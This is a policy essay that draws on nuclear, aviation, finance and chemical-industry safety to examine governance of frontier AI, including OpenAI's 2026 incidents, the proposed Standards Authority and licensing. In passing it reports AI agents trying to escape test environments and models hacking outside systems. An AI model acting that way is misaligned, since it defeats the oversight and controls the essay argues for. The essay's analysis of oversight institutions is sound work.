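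The training probably helped, though perhaps by less than that difference suggests. The trained hospitals went from 17 deaths per 1,000 operations to 14, and the others from 15 to 14. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and those that start with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. But when Neily and colleagues matched hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was still about 50 percent greater in the trained ones. Deaths also fell by about 0.5 more per 1,000 operations for every three months a hospital took part.

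Researchers mostly measure safety culture as a whole with surveys, which ask staff, for example, whether managers respond to safety concerns. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analyzed 2,876 responses from 63 American nuclear sites. Sites with better scores tended to do better on several measures of performance, both at the time and a year later. Earlier studies that pooled results from many workplaces found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety culture and accidents or injuries. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in accidents or injuries associated with variation in culture, about 5 to 15 percent.

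Injuries may also lower survey scores, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their company's safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that injuries predicted a company's survey scores better than the scores predicted injuries. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) matched survey answers from 7,728 employees at 62 sites with accident records from the year before and the year after. Employees' views of routine housekeeping were related to environmental harm in both years, which suggests that a survey can give some warning but also reflects past accidents.

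A survey would be even harder to validate for frontier AI. With 63 nuclear sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.25 to be statistically significant. With five AI companies, it would have to be stronger than about 0.88, far above anything researchers have found elsewhere. A regulator could compare teams within a company instead, but even that may not work. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a scale designed to measure safety culture at one plant failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

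### Whether good organization is enough

None of this evidence shows that a good culture can prevent the rare disasters that matter most, and sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether it can. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had few serious accidents for such dangerous work. Their high-reliability theory holds that well-run organizations can operate hazardous systems safely. In these organizations, leaders put safety first, people back each other up and train constantly, and in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. In one well-known case, a sailor admitted to losing a tool on a carrier's flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the aircraft in the air to land elsewhere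 while the crew searched, and the next day they held a ceremony to praise the sailor.

Charles Perrow reached the opposite conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that disasters are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure causes the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. According to Perrow, adding safeguards can make things worse because each one adds complexity. Reorganizing doesn't solve the problem either, since complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise and tightly coupled systems need people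 who follow central instructions exactly. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power, but to keep flying and make it safer.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on America's control of its nuclear weapons. This should have been a good case for high-reliability theory, because the weapons had never caused an accidental war, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an airfield in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan also found that military organizations often hid such failures or explained them away, which limited what they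 learned. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

The same episode can support the other side, since someone did stop the planes. Both theories are hard to refute. If an organization has a disaster, defenders of high-reliability theory can say it was never highly reliable, and if it doesn't, Perrow's supporters can say it hasn't operated for long enough. No American commercial plant has had a core melt since Three Mile Island, which is some evidence that organization matters a great deal.

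Perrow's most useful point for an AI company is that slack is partly a design choice. Thousands of AI agents working together form a complex system, but how tightly coupled it is depends on how fast people can stop it. When OpenAI cut the time needed to stop a training run from hours to seconds, it loosened the coupling, which staff training could not have done.

### How NASA came to accept warning signs

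On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had known since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, that the gas could damage these seals. Engineers studied the damage, decided that enough of the seal had survived, and accepted that amount of damage on later flights. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

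The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because the forecast temperature was much lower than at any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The engineers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe.

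Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger disaster, rather than breaking them to keep to the schedule, as many people had assumed. Years of reasonable-looking decisions had changed what everyone regarded as normal. NASA made a similar mistake with foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle during launches. In 2003 the foam destroyed Columbia and killed another seven people.

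An AI company could drift in the same way. If an agent tries to get out of its test environment, the company closes the gap it used, and nobody gets hurt, the next attempt may look like a familiar kind of bug. OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 could be the start of such a pattern, but they could also show that the company is learning, since monitoring caught the September leak quickly. The way to tell which is to write down in advance what the company would do about a third incident.

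### OpenAI in October 2026

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that month, thinks the company relies on failures to find its problems. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, which it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument in The Atlantic that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he attributed the recent mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. He thinks AI companies don't know how to work this way but people in other industries do.

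Constantin quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, so he was well placed to see how it made decisions, though his essay is one person's account. Aviation also learned by trial and error, so the method isn't wrong in itself. It becomes unacceptable when a single failure could do enormous harm, and people at OpenAI may reasonably disagree about how close that point is. The company had just called off the release of a new model that failed safety tests, which is what INSAG would have hoped to see. It is less reassuring that Robinson was among the company's longest-serving employees after three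 and a half years. Fast hiring partly explains this, but such short tenures mean few people there remember why an old safeguard exists.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public at about the same time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal had reported on October 1 that they allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organization.

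ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests. OpenAI said on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

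Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers shared or which act broke which rule. An AI company does need to keep secrets, since a leaked security detail could help someone steal a model. But even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's explanation gives other employees little idea of what they are allowed to tell investigators, so cautious employees will tell them less. The three researchers wrote that they feared messages about their dismissals had already had this effect.

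The nuclear industry calls a workplace where employees feel unable to raise safety concerns a chilled work environment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) attributes severe safety problems at two American plants, Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, to managers who ignored workers or retaliated against them. Before Millstone could restart in the late 1990s, the NRC made its owner hire independent monitors to check whether workers felt able to raise concerns. OpenAI could voluntarily set up a similar check by letting an outsider interview its safety staff in confidence and publish a summary.

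### Procedures for an AI company

Each of these practices can become a procedure that an auditor could check. The procedures in the table are suggestions and would need trials.

| Practice | Procedure at an AI company | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Safety ahead of schedule | Bonuses don't depend on launch dates alone, and the board sees every safety objection that managers overruled | No launch has ever slipped for safety reasons |
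| Crew resource management | Before a major training run or release, the team discusses what could go wrong, and the most junior person speaks first | The minutes never record a disagreement |
| Just culture | Staff who promptly report their own honest mistakes face no penalty, and a panel from other teams decides what counts as reckless | Monitors or outsiders find most mistakes before the people who made them report them |
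| Authority to stop work | Anyone on duty can halt a run, and someone with no stake in the deadline has to approve the restart | Nobody has ever used it, or the people who did soon left |
| Three lines of defense | The research team answers for its model's risks, a separate safety group can block a run or release, and auditors report to the board | The head of research can overrule the safety group without the board finding out |
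| Resisting the normalization of deviance | The company sets limits before a test, and reviewers see all past exceptions together | The limits move after the results come in |

Letting engineers stop a run will cost money. To use invented numbers, if a halted run wastes $100,000 an hour and checking a false alarm takes three hours, ten false alarms a year would cost $3 million. A company that has decided in advance to pay this can thank an engineer who raises a false alarm. If it hasn't, an engineer deciding whether to stop a run will be thinking about the $300,000 that a false alarm would cost.

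Researchers will also object that they can't follow a checklist for something nobody has done before. INSAG answered that new and unusual tasks that affect safety need written procedures most. That seems right for training the most capable agents but would be excessive for a small experiment on an old model, so a company would have to decide which work counts as hazardous.

Documents alone are poor evidence of culture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2011 policy statement encouraged plant owners to maintain a positive safety culture, but Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* that it didn't require them to. A legal requirement, though, might only produce more policy statements. Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations visit plants to review their cultures in person, and an AI auditor would need similar access to staff and records.

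Davis-Besse shows what such an auditor might look for. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. For years rust and dried acid had clogged the building's air filters so quickly that workers changed them every couple of days instead of about once a month, while the plant kept running. At an AI company the equivalent might be an alarm that staff routinely dismiss. An auditor could take ten recent incidents and find out who noticed each one first, how long it took to reach someone who could act, and what happened to the person who reported it.

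Former employees can be just as informative, if they are free to talk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

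## Building the institutional layer: industry bodies that police their members

An outside reviewer who wants to interview a company's engineers needs an employer, a budget and a way to make the company cooperate. In a few industries, companies provide these by setting up a self-regulatory organization, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, often under a public agency's supervision. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) enforces its rules mostly by embarrassing members in private, while the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) fines and expels them.

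### How INPO reviews a plant

In October 1979 the presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened that December. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff also came from the Navy, where tough inspections were routine.

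About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some work for INPO, and others work at plants run by other companies. They watch shift handovers, follow maintenance crews and see how operators handle a simulated emergency. They compare what they see with INPO's standards of excellence, which go well beyond the legal minimum. The company then has to say how it will fix each weakness, and the next team checks whether it did. The visiting engineers also take good ideas back to their own plants, which government inspectors can't do.

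INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the grades private. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes a closed annual meeting at which its president showed the assembled chief executives each company's grades. An executive with a bad grade had to face peers whose own plants might close if his had an accident.

Insurance adds financial pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with good INPO grades. It belongs to the companies it insures, so the owners of well-run plants help pay for damage at a badly run one. The NRC requires each plant's owner to carry about $1 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the site after an accident. Since the insurer covers only INPO members, a company that INPO expelled could lose its insurance and then its license. Expulsion works better as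 a threat than as a punishment, because it could leave a plant uninsured with nuclear fuel still on the site.

Secrecy probably makes people at the plants more candid, but it prevents the public from judging INPO's work. A campaign group sued to make the NRC release INPO reports it held, and lost in 1992.

For years, INPO repeatedly criticized how Philadelphia Electric ran its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the company changed little. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company took INPO's advice seriously only after the shutdown. INPO's president told the company that its recovery plan wasn't good enough, and in early 1988 the company's chairman and president both announced that they were leaving.

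In 1980, the average American reactor shut down automatically in response to a fault about seven times a year. By the late 1990s, the rate was less than once a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and the figures don't separate their contributions. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse during the years when acid was eating through the reactor's lid, but missed the damage.

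### Why the nuclear companies cooperated

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees argues that the owners of good nuclear plants wanted someone to watch the worst operator, who could ruin them all, and were willing to be watched in return. Over time, in his account, INPO turned this fear into a shared professional morality, in which it was shameful to run a plant that merely met the legal requirements.

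Fear of a shared disaster doesn't guarantee cooperation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five AI companies would each lose $100 billion if a disaster led governments to shut down the industry. One of them can reduce the yearly chance of this by one in 1,000 if it delays its models for extra tests. That reduction is worth $100 million a year to each company, or $500 million to all five. If the delay would lose the company $300 million in business to competitors, it won't delay on its own, even though the five together would gain. If all five agree to delay, most of that loss disappears, because no competitor has a newer model to offer. But each company would then gain by breaking the agreement and releasing first, so somebody has to be able to catch and punish violators.

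The electricity companies of 1979 had much less reason to cheat. Most were monopolies in their own regions, and state regulators usually let them pass their costs on to customers. A company in Ohio could share what it knew about pumps with one in Georgia without losing customers. Many of the people involved had also served in the US nuclear navy.

The arrangement survived the arrival of competition in the late 1990s, when many American reactors began selling power in open markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared them with reactors that stayed under the old system and found no sign that safety had worsened. On some measures it had improved. This is only partly encouraging for AI. INPO had already been running for almost 20 years when competition arrived, and a power company can't take over the market by being first with a better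 product, as an AI company might.

### How FINRA enforces its rules

With few exceptions, a US firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, so FINRA's authority doesn't depend on members believing that one firm's failure would hurt them all. About 3,300 firms belong, with more than 600,000 registered brokers. FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years and the riskier ones more often. It can demand documents and testimony from firms and their brokers, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

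Penalties run from small fines to expulsion. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that time, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $13 million. Among other things, Robinhood had given customers false information about how much money they had.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA much as FINRA inspects brokers. A firm can appeal a penalty inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body would otherwise be using government power without the government's control.

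Membership was voluntary at first. A 1938 law let brokers form associations under SEC supervision, and FINRA's main predecessor started the following year. The law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so firms that didn't join found it hard to do much business. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms in 1983. This is a fairly good precedent for Hassabis's idea of starting with voluntary reviews and requiring them later. But the change took more than 40 years, and the government supervised the body from the start.

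FINRA has also missed enormous frauds. Its staff and their predecessors examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering that he was stealing from clients of his investment business, though that business lay outside their authority, which partly excuses them. They had less excuse for missing the fraud of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a member firm. An inquiry ordered by FINRA's board found that at least five sources had given credible warnings by 2005. Compulsory membership and heavy fines are of little use if examiners don't follow up on the warnings they receive.

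### Self-regulation without penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. A few years later the American industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a program of codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and dealing with neighbors, and required every member to sign up. But in the early years no outside auditor checked whether companies followed the codes, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring them.

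In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced its members' pollution. They used government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting the chemicals by toxicity. They estimated how much pollution was normal for each plant's size and type of business, and tracked whether the plant improved against that standard. Companies that polluted more than normal were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. After joining, members improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because bad performers can join for the reputation and change little.

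Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study couldn't measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two later studies. They found that joining the program raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but cut their accidents by roughly two thirds.

That combination fits Rees's argument surprisingly well. An explosion at a chemical plant makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a plant that releases slightly too much solvent usually goes unnoticed. An AI industry body might likewise handle break-ins and other spectacular failures reasonably well, even without penalties, but do a poor job on harms that build up slowly or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

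### From the Hassabis plan to the Standards Authority

Hassabis's plan, published on July 14, 2026, borrowed FINRA's structure but not, at first, its powers. Companies would share a model up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous abilities, attempts to get around safeguards and signs of deception. Companies would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the reviews became compulsory, they would cover any frontier model released in the United States, foreign or American, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source world. In a serious enough situation, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

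The government seemed interested at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on July 23, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan, and the companies' plan for a body with federal oversight stalled with it.

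The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies held these talks before September 12, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The next day Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needed guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they would protect.

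On September 24 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies had decided to set up a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write rules for outside testing before release and for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices and decide who was qualified to audit them, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The working group hadn't settled whether the authority would test models itself, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive.

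Within about ten weeks, a plan for a federally supervised body had become a plan for a private one. The new plan had no federal supervision, which the rest of FINRA's model depends on.

### The Joint Commitment of September 29

Five days after that report, President Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. The accord is separate from the Standards Authority, although the two overlap.

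The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a committee of independent board members would review internal reports on how well the controls were working. This resembles the three lines of defense in banks, with outside evaluators added.

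Nobody announced a way to enforce the deal. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the deal's text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which leaves room for something stricter. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the deal only a start, but Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled.

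In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the commitment as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a step forward, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. News on the day of the signing supported Pascal's argument. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

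The commitment has some force because it is public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive consumers about their own practices, so it might have a case against a company that announced independent evaluations and then skipped them. But the promises are broad enough that a company could keep them in many ways, some of them nearly worthless. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI misuse.

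### What the Standards Authority lacks

The table compares the older bodies with the Standards Authority as journalists described it in September 2026.

| | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | In theory, but it would struggle to insure its plant | Rarely, if it trades for the public | Yes |
| Do members compete? | Hardly at all when it began | Yes | Yes, fiercely |
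| How many members? | Dozens of companies when it began | About 3,300 firms | Three planned founders |
| What happens to a bad member? | A low grade, pressure from peers, dearer insurance | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No penalties set out |
| Who governs it? | Mostly industry executives | A board with a public majority | Not announced |
| Which agency stands behind it? | The NRC, which can close a plant | The SEC, which approves rules and hears appeals | None |

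As described, the Standards Authority is closer to Responsible Care than to either of the bodies it is modeled on. Its founders compete with each other, as brokers do, so they have a strong reason to cheat, but it wouldn't have FINRA's power to punish them. And an AI company that ignored it wouldn't risk losing its insurance or license, as a nuclear operator would if it ignored its own industry body.

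Having so few members would also make the authority dependent on each one. FINRA can expel a broker and lose little of its income. If five AI companies paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the authority's budget, and any of them could badly weaken it by leaving. Fines would also need to be larger than FINRA's. A penalty the size of Robinhood's would be about 0.004 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which, as Basu reports, OpenAI was trying to raise money.

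One advantage of a small membership is that members can watch each other. Five chief executives in a room would know whose model had caused the latest incident. INPO's private grades might therefore be easier to copy than FINRA's fines, at least among companies that believe a disaster at one would hurt them all. Unlike the nuclear executives of 1979, however, AI executives would have to reveal embarrassing failures to competitors who are trying to hire their staff and win their customers.

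The authority could also set some penalties by contract. Each member could deposit, say, $1 billion with an independent trustee and forfeit part of it if a panel found a serious violation. Large customers could insist on certification, much as American shops and insurers came to expect the UL mark on electrical goods. A company could still leave, but it would lose its deposit and have to explain its departure to customers. Neither idea deals with a developer that never joins. Hassabis's original plan covered foreign and open models by controlling access to the American market, which only the government can do.

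### Who pays the examiner

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think a body inspired by FINRA and answerable to a public agency could be reasonable. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi now heads the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution. They list five questions the body's designers must answer, about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

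The independence of evaluators paid by the AI industry has been compared to that of credit-rating agencies before 2008. A bank that wanted to sell bonds backed by mortgages paid an agency to rate them, and could go to another agency if it disliked the likely rating. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Mistaken models of house prices explain part of this failure, and it is hard to say how much was due to the fees.

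An experiment in India gives cleaner evidence. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. For that half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

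An AI standards body could already copy most of this audit scheme. Companies would pay into a common fund and the body would assign each one an auditor, so auditors would gain nothing by being lenient. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two engineers with the same instrument should get roughly the same reading from a chimney, but two teams testing a model for deception may disagree because they asked different questions. The Council on Foreign Relations paper likewise finds no settled science of testing frontier models, and adds that reports often leave out how uncertain the results are.

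The three authors would also split up the work so that people who define "safe" and "tested" take no money from AI companies, while industry money could pay for testing tools that every evaluator shares. This is a better safeguard than a public majority on the board, because critics worry that even FINRA's public members gradually develop conflicts of interest. But taxpayers or charities would then have to pay for the standards, and the three companies' plan doesn't include the government. If the founders pay for everything, they should at least commit several years of funding in advance, so that nobody can threaten to withdraw it during an argument over a test.

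### Access and secrets

FINRA's examiners can demand what they need, while AI evaluators mostly see what a company chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. Three founders that are serious about the Standards Authority could fix this without any law by signing a standing contract that gives its testers the same access to every new model. Whether they sign will be a good early test of their intentions. The shortage of experts is harder to fix, since most people who can test a frontier model well already work for the companies that build them. Borrowing engineers from other members, as INPO does, would help, but an engineer from Google can't easily spend two weeks looking through OpenAI's unreleased work.

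National security is a problem that neither older body had in this form. A report on how to make a model write a new computer worm could help a foreign army in a way that an INPO report on a badly maintained pump could not, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that if the security agencies get too close, the body becomes an arm of them without their protections, but if they stay away, a dangerous ability may go unexamined until another country finds it. A partial answer would be for testers to work on the companies' own computers, so that the body never holds copies of the models or a single library of their weaknesses.

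Foreign governments may not accept its verdicts anyway. The three authors expect allies in Europe and Asia to resist an American body that the industry pays for. Stan reports that on September 22 the EU and 21 countries called for international oversight of frontier AI. The authors also doubt that the public would trust tests that cover only what companies and security agencies fear and leave out jobs, privacy and inequality. They are probably right about trust, but a body that tried to certify a model's effect on inequality would never finish. The industry body would do better to admit that its tests cover a few dangers and that other institutions have to deal with the rest.

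### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to limit their own activities can violate antitrust law, even for a good cause. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

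Public statements in favor of the same policy are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, since people may lawfully hold the same opinion and lobby for it. A working body that told its members when they could release their models would be a much easier target for an antitrust case. Good intentions might not protect it. In the 1970s an American engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and the engineers couldn't overrule it. An agreement on how to test a model is easier to defend than one on when to release it. The coordinated slowdown is therefore the part of Hassabis's plan that most needs the government's permission.

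Excluding a company also carries legal risk. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer named Harold Silver, and wouldn't tell him why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange in 1963, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC supervised them, though such price-fixing would normally be plainly illegal. If the Standards Authority refused to certify a model from Cohere and big customers then dropped the company, Gomez's complaint about a cartel could become a lawsuit. Published criteria, a hearing and an independent appeal would help the authority defend itself, but they wouldn't give it the protection that a stock exchange gets from SEC supervision.

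Government supervision would therefore help with the authority's legal problems as well as its lack of power. In 1938 Congress passed a law that gave the stockbrokers' association a legal basis and put it under the supervision of the SEC, which had already existed for four years. AI has no comparable agency. The Commerce Department's center can test models, but it has no authority to approve an industry's rules or hear an appeal from a company the industry has shut out.

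## Building the governmental layer: licenses, rules and powers

Before a public agency could supervise an AI industry body, Congress would have to create the agency and decide what it could order companies to do and who could fire its leaders. The FAA, the NRC and the bank supervisors rely on much the same powers despite their separate histories.

### What the older agencies can do

Airliners, reactors and national banks all need an agency's approval before they start operating, so the burden of proof is on the company. If the FAA doubts a calculation, it can wait for better evidence without having to show that the aircraft is dangerous, and the manufacturer loses money in the meantime. The agencies also have a right to information, so bank examiners can read loan files and board minutes, and NRC inspectors can enter a control room unannounced.

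Regulators can order companies to stop an activity or, less severely, limit their growth. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. It lifted the cap only in 2025. An AI agency could forbid a company to train a larger model until the company fixed its security. Customers would keep the products they already had, so the agency might be more willing to use this power than to shut down a service that millions of people rely on.

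Fines matter less to large companies than people tend to assume. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations, while the earlier grounding of the 737 MAX had cost the company roughly $20 billion. Bank supervisors can also ban an executive from the industry for life, a penalty that shareholders can't bear on the executive's behalf.

The last power is to raise money. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on a review. Fees protect an agency from budget fights, but they are dangerous if companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings institutions, which could switch to another regulator if they found it too strict. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, came under its supervision in 2007.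 Congress abolished the office after several of its largest lenders failed.

In September 2026, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, proposed an agency with most of these powers. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) calls for five commissioners who could investigate companies, require regular reports, write rules and impose civil penalties. They could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review their decisions, and the commissioners would generally have to weigh costs against benefits when writing rules. The commission would publish a report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation.

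He is unsure whether the commission would license AI companies or take its funding from them, and says of each, "This is not clear." Without licensing, it would have the NRC's structure but lack its main power. It would have to notice a dangerous model and act against it, possibly within hours, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### License or notification

If a license is required, a company can't release a model until the government agrees, whereas a notification rule lets it go ahead after telling the government its plans, unless someone stops it.

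Official US policy is a weak form of notification. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

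Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

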